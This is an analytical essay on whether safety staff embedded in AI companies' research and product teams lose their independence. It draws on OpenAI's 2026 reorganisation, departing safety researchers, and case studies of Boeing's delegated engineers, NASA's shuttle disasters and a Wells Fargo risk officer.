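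Chen defended the July merger by pointing to the faster pace of training and releases. He had made a related argument about research in general, telling the Financial Times that combining research with real-world use improves the company's science "by speeding up feedback, learning cycles, and rigor", as Dataconomy reported. This is probably true of safety research as well. If a safeguard fails in ordinary use, a team that works on both research and products will hear about it within days. But fast feedback helps only with failures that show up quickly, and the hazards the Preparedness team was set up to assess may give no warning in everyday use.

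### Is a research organisation a host team?

OpenAI moved its safety teams under an executive who runs research, not under the managers responsible for ChatGPT's growth. Researchers care less than product managers about weekly usage figures, and they can earn a reputation by discovering that something is wrong. Glaese's background is in alignment, so her loyalties may well lie with safety. She may also be able to slow down research without first persuading another vice-president.

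On the other hand, OpenAI sells the models its researchers train. Chen linked the demands on safety to shorter release cycles, and when a company releases models that often, its research and launch schedules are nearly the same. A safety engineer on such a team works with colleagues who have spent months on the model and want people to use it.

On paper, OpenAI's safety staff have some protection. An engineer who assesses biological risk reports up to Jain, the head of safety, who has more say over her career than a product manager does. Jain reports to Glaese, who is responsible for both research and safety. Glaese reports to Chen, according to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*. A conflict of interest higher in this chain would have to pass through Jain to affect the engineer. Jain could resist it or pass it on unintentionally, for example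 by asking staff to work faster.

If the risk leads work inside existing teams, as the Financial Times described, they count as embedded staff who report to the safety organization. That reporting line would protect them well from a product manager's review, but very little from the slower influence of colleagues they like.

### The other labs

Google DeepMind has a group outside the development team run some of its model evaluations. Google's 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5 calls these "assurance" evaluations and distinguishes them from the tests developers run as they work. The group runs them at milestones such as the end of a training run, keeps its test data from the developers, and tells them only in general terms what it found. Developers therefore can't train the model to pass these evaluations, and the evaluators don't work to the developers' deadline, though both groups work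 for the same company.

Microsoft has a central Office of Responsible AI, which sets policy, and other responsible AI staff spread across the company. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* of 2024 counted more than 400 people who worked on responsible AI, over half of them full-time. According to Platformer, Microsoft moved most of its ethics and society team, which once had about 30 members, to other parts of the company in 2022 and laid off the rest in March 2023. An executive had told the team that there was great pressure to get OpenAI's newest models to customers, and that more of the ethics work would move into individual product teams.

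The Information reported that Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to the group that builds its generative AI products. This is embedding in the strict sense, and it would have been a good chance to study capture because the same people did similar work before and after the move. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

Anthropic has had several dedicated safety research teams, including the Safeguards Research team that Mrinank Sharma led until February 2026. In October 2024 it made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, its "responsible scaling officer". Under the policy at the time, he and the chief executive decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Kaplan therefore had a stake in both the research and the safety decision, much as Glaese now does at OpenAI.

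Companies reorganise often, and some of these descriptions are two or three years old, so they are more useful as a list of possible arrangements than as a guide to current ones. At both Microsoft and OpenAI, managers gave speed as a reason for moving safety work closer to the people who build the systems.

### David Robinson and Joe Benton

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic in October 2026. He had been responsible for the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had also led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for catastrophic risks, according to Newtalk's *OpenAI前工程師：AI業應效法核電廠採多重安全防護* (2026). He led transparency work on the safety team, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits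 With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), so he was not embedded in a product team, though his work followed the launch schedule.

Robinson considered whether he should have stayed and fought for changes in staffing and culture, but wrote that he and his colleagues "were so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes this passage from TechCrunch's report on the essay. The time pressure he describes closely resembles the effect of a launch date on an engineer who has no time for open-ended search, but it is not evidence that anyone softened a verdict. Robinson may always have had doubts and lacked the time to act on them, or he may have developed them late, after a dozen reports. Until a person resigns, outsiders will find it hard to distinguish slowly changing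 his mind from being captured.

He also wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aircraft or nuclear reactor safety. If so, the company's safety staff had few colleagues who had learned elsewhere what an independent reviewer should do. The research on auditors suggests that identifying with a profession in this way may help people resist pressure from a client.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was making significant changes to strengthen security in its research and testing environments, expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. The statement that Bot Mutiny printed didn't address the sprinting. Robinson disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm, and he was arguing for stronger incentives from outside the company. But people who weren't making that argument have described the same pace. Calvin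 French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in June 2025, wrote about a seven-week sprint that produced Codex, its coding assistant (Shibu, 2025, *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI*). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman fondly recalled a sleepless 24 hours at his previous company, Stripe, in which the team finished a job that was supposed to take nine months.

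Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that many of his former colleagues "are terrified by the risks of the systems they are building". His manager had been Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%.

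This counts against the idea that working at an AI company makes safety staff complacent about AI, but Benton's account doesn't show whether it makes them lenient about a particular model. He describes people who feel trapped between continuing, which may make them part of enormous harm, and stopping, which would let someone less conscientious take their place. The argument for staying could be correct, but it doesn't depend on how any one model performs in its tests, so a person who accepts it can find a reason to carry on after almost any result.

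Benton also believes that competition makes every leading company, not just Anthropic, invest too little in safety. If he is right, the pressure reaches a central safety team as easily as an embedded one. He argued for more outside evaluations when he was about to join an organisation that does them, though he presumably chose the job because he already held that view.

### Why resignations say little about capture

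Testimony from former staff comes mainly from people who resigned in protest, and they were not captured, at least not by the time they left. Captured staff see little to protest about, so they don't resign in protest and are almost entirely missing from this testimony.

The number of public resignations reveals little about how many embedded safety staff have been captured. In a hypothetical example, two companies each have 100 embedded safety staff. At the first, 20 are captured, and 5% of the other 80 resign publicly each year, for a total of four. At the second, 60 are captured. Conditions there are worse, so 10% of the other 40 resign publicly, which is also four. A journalist who interviewed all eight people would hear similar complaints and couldn't tell that the second company had three times as many captured staff. If that company went on to capture everyone, the resignations would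 stop and its safety department would look calm from the outside.

News coverage adds to the problem because quiet departures seldom make the news. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI noisily within about a week in February 2026. French-Owen said there was no drama behind his departure and he just wanted a fresh start. His blog post also got attention, but most people who leave for such reasons never write one.

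Staff who leave also tend to describe losing arguments. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for a long time before he reached a breaking point. He had evidently kept his own view, and the company had overruled him.

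The interview studies have the same weakness in a milder form. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, so at most about one in six agreed to talk. Many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Participants knew the interviews were about obstacles to AI ethics, and people who saw none had less reason to reply.

One interview gives an idea of what a captured person might say. Siva, a director at a large technology company who didn't work on ethics, said he had never needed to consult the fairness team and that problems rarely surfaced close to a launch because the company was well managed. But academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. A safety engineer who had fully adopted her team's outlook would probably give the same answers as one whose team really had no problems. An interviewer would need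 outside evidence to tell them apart, such as the academics' criticism in Siva's case.

People who leave safety jobs can still give useful evidence if they describe what happened to others, or to themselves before they changed their minds. The confessions by Bengio and Sharma in the last section are of the second type. A company could learn much more by asking everyone who leaves a safety job, including those who leave happily, the same questions about particular cases. For example, even a person with no complaints can answer the question "Did you ever clear something that you would have flagged in your first month?"

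Short tenures may also limit capture. OpenAI had around 1,000 staff when French-Owen joined in May 2024 and 3,000 a year later, so at least two-thirds had been there for about a year or less. Most could not have drifted for the eighteen months that the engineer in the logging example spent with her team. But newcomers learn what is normal from the people around them, so a team that has already relaxed its standards will pass on the relaxed ones.

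### Launches that did stop

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and companies would seldom hold anything back if their safety staff were thoroughly captured. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) describes the release as delayed, while other outlets describe it as dropped. Pusateri said more generally that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", and The News International also mentioned a pause in training when it covered Robinson's resignation.

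These decisions lost the company time and money, and they are good evidence that its leaders sometimes accept bad news, but they reveal less about embedded staff. In the statement, Pusateri didn't name a model or explain who asked for a pause. It would count against capture if a safety engineer in the model team raised the concern, but a concern from a central team, an outside evaluator or a government would show only that somebody was still willing to object.

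Even a captured reviewer reports some problems. The reviewer in the first section's example still flagged half of the real ones, and an engineer who depends on her product manager still reports the terrible ones. A company full of such people would stop an obviously dangerous model but release some moderately dangerous ones. Distinguishing it from a healthy company requires knowing how many real problems got through, which a list of cancelled launches doesn't show.

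### What is documented, and what nobody publishes

The pressures are well documented. Staff at several firms have described how being listened to depended on launch dates, how metrics left out the harm they worried about, and how speaking up could damage a career. Reports of rushed testing before GPT-4o's launch fit this pattern. In 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive and divided the work on catastrophic risks among existing teams.

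The claim that such pressures change what embedded safety staff conclude is an inference from evidence on auditors and inspectors and from laboratory experiments. The inference is reasonable because the conditions are so similar. But none of the interviews and resignations above includes a clear case of an embedded safety engineer at an AI company who cleared a model she would once have stopped. They don't show that such cases are rare either, since the people involved would be the least likely to report them. Any figure for how many safety staff are captured is therefore a guess.

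No leading lab appears to publish who writes its embedded safety staff's performance reviews, whose comments count towards them, or whether those staff share in a launch bonus. The labs also don't seem to publish how often embedded staff object compared with central reviewers, or whether anyone rereads the cases embedded staff clear. They could publish most of this without revealing anything about a model. OpenAI took a small step in August 2026, when it said for the first time that its risk leads report to Jain. It did so only because a newspaper had reported that the team no longer existed.

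## What happened to safety engineers inside Boeing and NASA programmes?

Boeing has faced far closer scrutiny than any AI company. After two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, investigators collected emails, surveys and interviews of a kind that no AI lab publishes. Much of this material concerns Boeing employees who check, on the government's behalf, whether the company's aircraft meet safety rules. Like embedded AI safety staff, they judge the work of colleagues they see every day.

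### How Boeing took over the people who check its aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. For more than 50 years it has delegated some of this work to manufacturers' engineers, because they know the product and the agency has too few engineers to do everything itself. Under the older system, the FAA appointed each of these engineers. Boeing paid the ones it employed, but each had a regular contact at the FAA who oversaw the delegated work.

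In 2009 the FAA granted Boeing an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which delegates certification work to the company instead of to individuals. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that Boeing then appointed and managed about 1,500 designated staff, with little FAA involvement. Company managers and advisers passed the staff's questions on to FAA specialists, partly to limit the number of enquiries the agency received. An international team of regulators found that designated engineers could contact the FAA office directly only for help understanding one of its documented methods, so they couldn't freely raise concerns. That office had 24 engineers, or one for every 60 or so designated staff.

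Boeing had paid these engineers under the old system too, so the new one probably changed the consequences of staying silent more than those of speaking up. A former Boeing safety engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that under the old one, "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" if they didn't decide as the FAA would. In the reporting rule from the section on performance reviews, this fear adds to *B*, the blame for a problem that later comes to light. The fear may have been exaggerated, though a threat can keep people honest if they believe in it. The FAA seldom revoked a designation, and in one case it took more than three years to drop an engineer whose work worried it.

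The FAA also delegated more certification work to Boeing as the MAX programme went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 tasks. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

By then there were already doubts about whether the unit's leaders represented the FAA or Boeing. The FAA's *Settlement Agreement* (2015), which ended 13 enforcement cases against Boeing, barred the unit's two top officers from arguing for the company in its discussions with the agency about specific compliance issues. The agreement describes this as a precaution against a potential conflict. The House committee went further, writing that the FAA's investigations had found designated staff representing Boeing's interests instead of the agency's. In the settlement, Boeing also agreed to consider the FAA's feedback when it evaluated managers with substantial compliance duties, which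 gave the agency a small influence over their careers.

### What designated engineers knew about the 737 MAX

Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically based on a single sensor's reading. In each crash, the sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots lost control.

In an 18-month investigation, the House committee's Democratic staff found several occasions when designated engineers knew something important about the MAX and the FAA did not hear of it. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed pilots would react in about four seconds. Several designated engineers knew about this test between 2015 and 2018, but none told the FAA, because no rule specifically required them to.

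In 2016 a test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft when MCAS kept activating, and a designated engineer asked whether airline pilots could cope. Boeing reviewed the question, decided there was no real violation of a requirement, and made minor adjustments. Another designated engineer asked what would happen if the sensor fed MCAS false data. Colleagues largely dismissed the question, and neither concern reached the FAA.

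Engineers who ask such questions have not been captured, at least not yet. What happened next is harder to classify, because the emails show what the engineers asked but not what they believed afterwards. As with the logging transcripts, colleagues had a plausible answer and the matter was closed. The answer may have persuaded the engineers, or they may have thought that asking was all their job required, or they may have accepted it because they wanted the programme to succeed.

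The committee's own explanation is that the designated engineers took too narrow a view of compliance, which would be goal displacement of the kind Merton described. This fits the simulator test especially well, because several people made the same choice about the same result. A shared idea of the job explains that more easily than each person's loyalty to the programme.

An episode from 2013 looks more like capture. Boeing staff worried that if they called MCAS a new function, the FAA might demand more certification work and pilot training. A designated engineer approved a plan to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing's lawyer told the committee that the team had agreed to keep the name MCAS, and the committee replied that the same document limited the name to internal use. If the committee is right, an engineer who was supposed to represent the FAA helped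 Boeing influence how the FAA saw MCAS. But this was one decision, and nobody can say that the engineer's judgement had shifted without knowing how he or she handled earlier cases.

All these cases involve an aircraft that crashed, and the investigators were looking for missed warnings. They had much less reason to look for cases where a designated engineer quietly got a design changed, so the report can't show how often the system worked.

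### How many felt pressure?

In November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its designated staff about undue pressure. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. More than 520 of the 1,500 staff took part, and 39% of those respondents reported pressure. The committee describes this in one place as pressure they had experienced and in another as potential pressure they had perceived, which is a weaker claim. Of those who reported pressure, 80% had encountered it more than once.

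Respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and their dual role as experts for the company and judges for the FAA. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. But 29% worried about what would happen to them if they did.

Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* (2022) gives the results of two later surveys.

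| Year | Who ran the survey | People who answered | Reported pressure or interference | Worried about reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Boeing | over 520 | 39% | 29% |
| 2019 | Boeing | about 600 | 40.1% | 37.1% |
| 2022 | Integrity Lab, for Boeing | about 710 | 13.9% | 24.1% |

The improvement in 2022 is large, and people may speak more openly to an outside firm than to their employer. But the FAA helped develop new questions for that survey, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The questionnaire also appears to have recorded people's location and job function, which may have made some wary.

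Between 2019 and 2022, the share of people who reported interference fell by about two-thirds, while the share who feared retaliation fell by only about a third. By 2022, more people feared retaliation than reported interference. After a company stops punishing objections, it may therefore take years before staff raise all of them.

These surveys measure intimidation and would miss capture almost entirely. Suppose 40 of 100 designated engineers hold views that the programme dislikes, and managers pressure all 40. The next year, only 14 report pressure. The other 26 may have kept their views and been left alone, or they may have adopted the programme's view, so that managers had no reason to pressure them. Only a check of the engineers' verdicts could distinguish these two outcomes.

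Claims Journal (2020) reported that the FAA had sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure in June 2019 and March 2020. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle allegations that staff at its 787 factory in South Carolina had pressured designated employees.

### Moving the reporting line

Boeing moved administration of the ODA unit away from its design engineers and business units in 2021. It also assigned many designated engineers to supervisors with certification experience, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson for them. In the terms used for AI companies, Boeing was trying to turn embedded staff into a central safety function.

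The evidence on what happened at Boeing is unusually good because a law passed after the crashes required an expert review. The FAA published the *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* in February 2024. The panel drew on more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff, seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of company documents. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The unit had shrunk to just over 1,000 people by then.

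The panel concluded that the restructuring had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but not removed them. Managers could still retaliate through salaries and through furlough rankings, which help decide whom the company sends home first when work runs short.

The panel's findings suggest why the reform had achieved less than it might have. Some designated engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to their old ones. The written procedures the panel read still described the old structure. The company supervisor who had authority over an engineer's pay and career also took part in the annual audit of the engineer's work for the FAA.

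Some designated staff told the panel that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently or gave them assignments they hadn't asked for. Neither response leaves much evidence. A manager can always give a business reason for a new assignment, and the employee may not be sure it is a punishment.

Managers who decided reviews, pay and promotions might also have to investigate safety reports from within their own reporting chain. Boeing had set up a confidential channel called Speak Up in 2019, but employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. The panel could not confirm that anyone consistently recorded or followed up concerns raised with managers.

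A designated engineer who held firm could still be overruled at a higher level. FAA staff described cases in which Boeing reached agreements with the agency's managers that overrode both the designated engineer and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. An engineer who had been through that might stop objecting because it seemed pointless, and a survey about fear would not detect this either.

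Boeing executives' incentives had changed only slightly. The panel calculated that product safety accounted for about 4% of their annual bonuses for 2022. When the panel asked for measurements showing whether the company's reforms of the ODA unit were working, Boeing supplied none.

The panel interviewed people and read documents, but did not compare designated engineers' verdicts with anyone else's. Its findings therefore provide strong evidence that many people still had reason to be afraid, but little evidence about whether anyone's judgement had changed.

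### The 777 and 787 engineers

Two months after the panel reported, SPEEA (2024), a union that represents more than 19,000 engineers and other staff, mostly at Boeing, described a case in which a poor review followed an objection. It said the dispute began in 2022, when two designated engineers insisted that Boeing redo an analysis of the onboard computer networks of the 777 and 787 because new FAA guidance called for different assumptions. Managers objected that this would cost money and delay production. The argument lasted nearly six months, the FAA backed the engineers, and Boeing redid the work.

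Both engineers received identical negative performance reviews the next time they were evaluated. According to the union, their manager admitted that he had marked them down at the request of managers on the two aircraft programmes, who had lost the argument. Boeing still refused to change the reviews. One engineer left in disgust, and the other filed a Speak Up complaint.

Boeing investigated and called the allegation unsubstantiated. It told the remaining engineer that the case met neither the legal threshold for interference nor the legal definition of retaliation. It sent the FAA a report on the complaint, as the rules required, but refused to give the union a copy.

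This is the union's account, and Boeing disputes its central claim. Identical reviews for two people are suspicious, though they could also reflect a manager's honest view that both had handled the dispute badly. If the union is right, moving the reporting line may not be enough to protect safety engineers. The programme managers did not write the reviews, but the person who did apparently followed their request. A head of safety who relies on product managers' accounts of his engineers' work could also end up acting on their wishes without noticing.

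The two engineers were not captured, since they kept their judgement through six months of argument and won. But their colleagues could see what happened afterwards, and the next engineer with a similar doubt may decide that the guidance is open to interpretation.

The union filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) in April 2024 to obtain Boeing's report to the FAA. The NLRB's public docket, *The Boeing Company* (2024), still listed the case as open that October, and neither side appears to have announced an outcome since. The charge concerned only Boeing's refusal to hand over information, so a union win would not have settled whether the managers retaliated.

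### What the FAA did with Boeing's authority

The FAA kept the delegation system, but in June 2022 it renewed Boeing's authority for three years instead of the usual five and asked for specific improvements, including better protection from pressure. It also gave every member of the unit a named contact at the agency, which restored part of the older system. In May 2025 it renewed the authority for another three years, to mid-2028.

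That September the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that an employee outside the unit had pressed a designated employee to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the designated employee had found that the aircraft did not meet the standards. If that is accurate, the pressure continued more than two years after the reorganisation, and it was again intimidation, since the designated employee had already reached the right conclusion about the aircraft.

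Later the same month, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing final airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. The FAA had withdrawn that power for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. The alternating schedule also allows the two groups' inspections to be compared. If the FAA's inspectors kept finding more faults than Boeing's staff on similar aircraft, the difference would be a fairly direct measure of leniency, though it would not show whether fear or loyalty was the cause.

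### Experts who were too far away

The FAA panel also found evidence against keeping safety experts at a distance. When Boeing designed the 757 and 767, its specialists in human factors (how people perceive and operate a machine) worked closely with pilots and engineers in the Seattle area. The panel called their work on flight decks the gold standard of the time. The specialists' influence declined after Boeing reorganised, cut staff, spread them across the company and moved its headquarters out of the area.

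This loss matters because the MAX's worst flaw was partly a human factors problem. Boeing had relied on pilots to recognise quickly what MCAS was doing. A strong group of specialists close to the design team might have questioned that assumption, though nobody can know whether they would have prevailed.

Designated engineers outside Washington state described a similar isolation. Some felt cut off from decisions and had little organised mentoring. In parts of the company, designers could not talk openly with designated engineers while still working on a design. The panel thought this might be harming the engineering. Some staff avoided talking to each other about compliance at all, because a heated technical argument could look like interference.

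AI companies could easily repeat this mistake. If every disagreement between a product manager and a safety engineer might lead to an investigation, both will prefer to say less, and the company will lose the early, informal conversations that were the reason for embedding the engineer. But the human factors specialists had been close to both the designers and each other. Their history is a reason not to scatter experts one by one, but it doesn't show that a well-staffed safety group with its own management must lose influence.

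### Challenger and the safety staff nobody called

The older NASA evidence concerns safety staff who objected too little, whereas most of the Boeing evidence concerns people who objected and met resistance. The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 because a rubber O-ring had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. All seven crew members died. The presidential commission that investigated titled one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program". After many hours of testimony, the commissioners realised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff.

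The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued by teleconference that it would be too cold for the O-rings to seal reliably. Nobody had thought to invite a NASA safety representative to the call. NASA managers challenged the engineers, and Thiokol's managers paused the call to talk privately. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund then changed his recommendation, and the launch went ahead.

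The Thiokol engineers were overruled, which is not capture. Lund changed his verdict within the hour without any new evidence about the O-rings. But he gave way only once, under open pressure from his superiors, so this was not capture either.

The commission found that at two NASA centres, Kennedy and Marshall, the safety, reliability and quality offices came under the organisations whose work they were supposed to check. At Marshall, which managed the boosters, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw shuttle hardware development. The whole department therefore had a solid reporting line to its host team.

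The safety offices were also badly understaffed. NASA had cut their staff at Marshall as the number of flights rose. At headquarters, the chief engineer had a staff of 20, one of whom spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality assurance, while another spent a tenth. Almost nobody had analysed the trend in O-ring damage from flight to flight, although engineers had been looking at the damage for years.

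The silence has at least two explanations. A safety office with too few people will miss problems however independent its members feel. Managers also seldom forget to invite people who regularly raise objections, so the missing invitation may mean that the safety staff had raised very few for years. The commission's evidence does not show how much each contributed, and they probably reinforced each other.

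### Columbia and the safety staff who were in the room

NASA created a new headquarters safety office after the Challenger disaster. Seventeen years later, insulating foam hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and on 1 February 2003 the damaged shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven people on board. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the safety organisations supporting the shuttle still depended largely on the shuttle programme for funding, and that this weakened their standing as independent advisers. Contrary to the Challenger commission's intention, the headquarters office set policy but did not run safety work at the centres.

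This time, safety representatives attended the meetings held during the flight about the foam. The board found that they went along with the analysis and its conclusions instead of questioning them independently. One safety contractor asked the representative on the damage assessment team about its analysis, was told it was adequate, and asked nothing further. The most senior safety official at headquarters deferred to the programme's managers on whether to get pictures of the wing.

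Other engineers were much more worried. Rodney Rocha, a NASA structures specialist who helped to lead the damage assessment, wanted those pictures. When he learned that managers had turned down the request, he wrote an email calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, and later explained that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. Rocha had already asked for the pictures through other channels and had not changed his mind, but he held back his strongest objection, so his case is closer to intimidation than to capture.

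The managers had also changed the standard of proof. The board observed that engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe, instead of showing that it was safe, as they normally would. In signal detection terms, this raised the threshold for everyone at once. Rocha's team had to prove there was a danger before it could get the pictures it needed as proof.

NASA's safety representatives come closer to capture than anyone in the Boeing evidence. They depended on the programme, had the chance to object, and accepted its conclusions, and there is no sign that anyone threatened them. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights without disaster, so they may sincerely have believed that this strike was harmless. Better information does not seem to explain their calm, because the engineers who had studied the strike most closely wanted more information.

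But the board also found that NASA's safety organisation lacked the means to do its own rigorous analysis, and that system safety engineers worked apart from mainstream engineering and had little effect on the shuttle's design. Safety representatives who can't check a calculation have little choice but to trust the engineers who made it. NASA's safety staff therefore depended on the programme for funding but lacked the close knowledge of its engineering that embedding is supposed to provide. The agency later set up a technical authority with independent funding, which addressed the financial dependence more directly than the lack of engineering knowledge.

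## What happened to risk officers and controllers inside business units?

A bank's risk officer works inside the business she monitors, such as mortgages or credit cards. She knows its products well, so she can usually check the figures she is shown, whereas NASA's safety representatives could not check the foam analysis themselves. In large companies, a business unit controller has a similar job as the senior accountant in one division, helping its managers plan and also reporting on them to headquarters.

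Banks usually organise their checks in three "lines of defence". The business and its own risk staff are the first line, a central risk department is the second, and internal audit is the third. At an AI company, embedded safety staff would belong to the first line and a central safety function to the second.

### A risk officer at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo's retail arm, the Community Bank, had more than 6,000 branches and a sales plan for each region. Its leaders called these "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Employees who fell behind feared for their jobs, and thousands of them opened accounts or ordered credit cards customers had not requested. The consulting firm PwC later estimated that there were about 1.9 million such accounts and cards between 2013 and 2016, though lawyers for former executives have criticised the methods behind such estimates.

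Claudia Russ Anderson was the Community Bank's group risk officer from 2004 to 2016. For most of that time she reported directly to Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the Community Bank and was devoted to its sales model, and had a secondary reporting line to a central risk executive. Bank policy required her to give "credible challenge", which meant putting forward a different view, even to her boss, when she thought the business's plans or pay schemes were too risky.

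Two investigations examined how she carried out this duty. The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the independent directors of Wells Fargo's board, drew on 100 interviews and a search of more than 35 million documents. The bank's federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), brought charges against her and held a 38-day hearing, which led to the *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025). Neither source is neutral, because the directors were explaining a scandal that happened while the board was responsible for the bank, and the OCC had supervised the bank throughout. The OCC also later set its own decision aside.

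### What she knew and what she passed on

Russ Anderson belonged to a group that met weekly to review misconduct cases. In November 2013 the head of investigations asked her in an email whether they really needed a monthly report "to tell us we have a systemic issue". A month earlier, she had been puzzled by a goal for selling savings accounts and wrote that her own family had one savings account and needed no more, so she could evidently still look at a sales goal as a customer would.

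Much less of this reached the people above her. In April 2014 she helped present the problem to the bank's main risk committee. When central risk staff asked beforehand for a frank account of what was not working, she replied that she would rather give it verbally, because "this deck is subject to the regulators review". According to the OCC, she then left it out of her spoken remarks as well and told the committee that the controls were adequate. The committee did learn that the Community Bank had dismissed about 1,000 people for such misconduct in 2013, but only because Michael Loughlin, the chief risk officer, asked how many there had been.

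A year later, the board's Risk Committee asked for the same kind of figure. A draft paper gave it as about 1% of the retail bank's employees in each of 2013 and 2014, but somebody removed it during a conference call, and none of the participants investigators interviewed could remember why. The independent directors concluded from the emails that Russ Anderson, with Tolstedt's support, had most likely argued that the figure was unreliable. The committee instead heard of 230 dismissals from a single investigation. The head of internal investigations had counted 1,229 departures for sales misconduct in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014.

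She also oversaw the team that searched account data for signs of misconduct. She testified that the team's cut-off was 99.99 in April 2014 and 99.95 a year later. If these were percentiles, as seems likely, a search of 100,000 employees would have flagged 10 people under the first cut-off and 50 under the second. Wells Fargo's threshold was written down, unlike the invisible raised thresholds that earlier sections described as capture. Loughlin first heard of the cut-off in April 2015 and found it troubling.

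The cut-off had a practical reason. In its 2020 charges, the OCC cited testimony from the bank's head of financial crimes that he had told her strict cut-offs limited the number of people caught but not the risk. He said she answered that a looser rule would identify many more employees than the team could reasonably handle. A safety team at an AI company that can investigate only about twenty transcripts a week faces the same problem. It may have to set a high threshold, but it should then tell everyone who reads its totals how many cases it left out.

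### Was it capture?

At her hearing, Russ Anderson said that she had not thought the misconduct was a significant problem for the bank, and that 3,477 dismissals over three years "didn't concern" her. She still held that view in American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*, where she pointed out that the bank dismissed 5,300 people in five years, less than one per branch per year. She is right, and the rate was closer to one for every six branches a year. But that figure counts only the people the bank caught, and her team was looking for the most extreme cases.

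Either she sincerely saw the problem as Tolstedt did, or she knew it was serious and reported it as minor. Both fit the definition of capture, but only if her judgement shifted after she took the job, and nobody has compared her judgements in 2014 with those she made when she started it. She began her career at a predecessor of the bank in 1980, so she may have trusted its sales culture from the beginning.

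Some of the evidence points to fear. When lawyers asked about the April 2014 presentation, she said there had been too little time to check the new material and that it might later "have a blowback at me". Under the reporting rule in the section on performance reviews, staff risk later blame if they stay silent, but she feared blame for what she put in writing. Engineers may have the same fear if their company keeps every safety memo and rereads them all after an accident.

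Russ Anderson's reports followed the views of her boss, Tolstedt, rather than those of the business as a whole, which suggests that career dependence mattered more than identification with the team. Many of her colleagues disagreed with Tolstedt. Senior regional managers, whose own results depended on sales, complained for years that the goals were too high and led to worthless accounts. One of them, Lisa Stevens, took the matter to Loughlin in 2012, and Tolstedt told her to stop talking to him. Some managers with sales targets therefore objected more openly than Russ Anderson, who was responsible for risk.

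The independent directors did not think that Russ Anderson or Tolstedt had wanted to encourage misconduct, and they credited Russ Anderson with improving the systems that detected it. They thought the two women probably withheld information so that they could fix the problem in their own way. It is easy to imagine the same motive in a product team, where an engineer may hold back a finding for two weeks because her colleagues have promised a fix.

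### What the regulator decided

The OCC first sought a $5 million penalty and a ban from banking. The administrative judge recommended $10 million, and in January 2025 the acting comptroller, Michael Hsu, imposed that sum and the ban. He found that she had failed to challenge the sales goals or pass on known risks, and had misled the agency's examiners.

She appealed, and the two sides settled that October. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2025) set aside the decision and replaced the penalty and the ban. She did not admit or pay anything, and she can work for a bank again if she first shows the order to the bank's president or chief executive. The order states that it is not a judgment on the merits.

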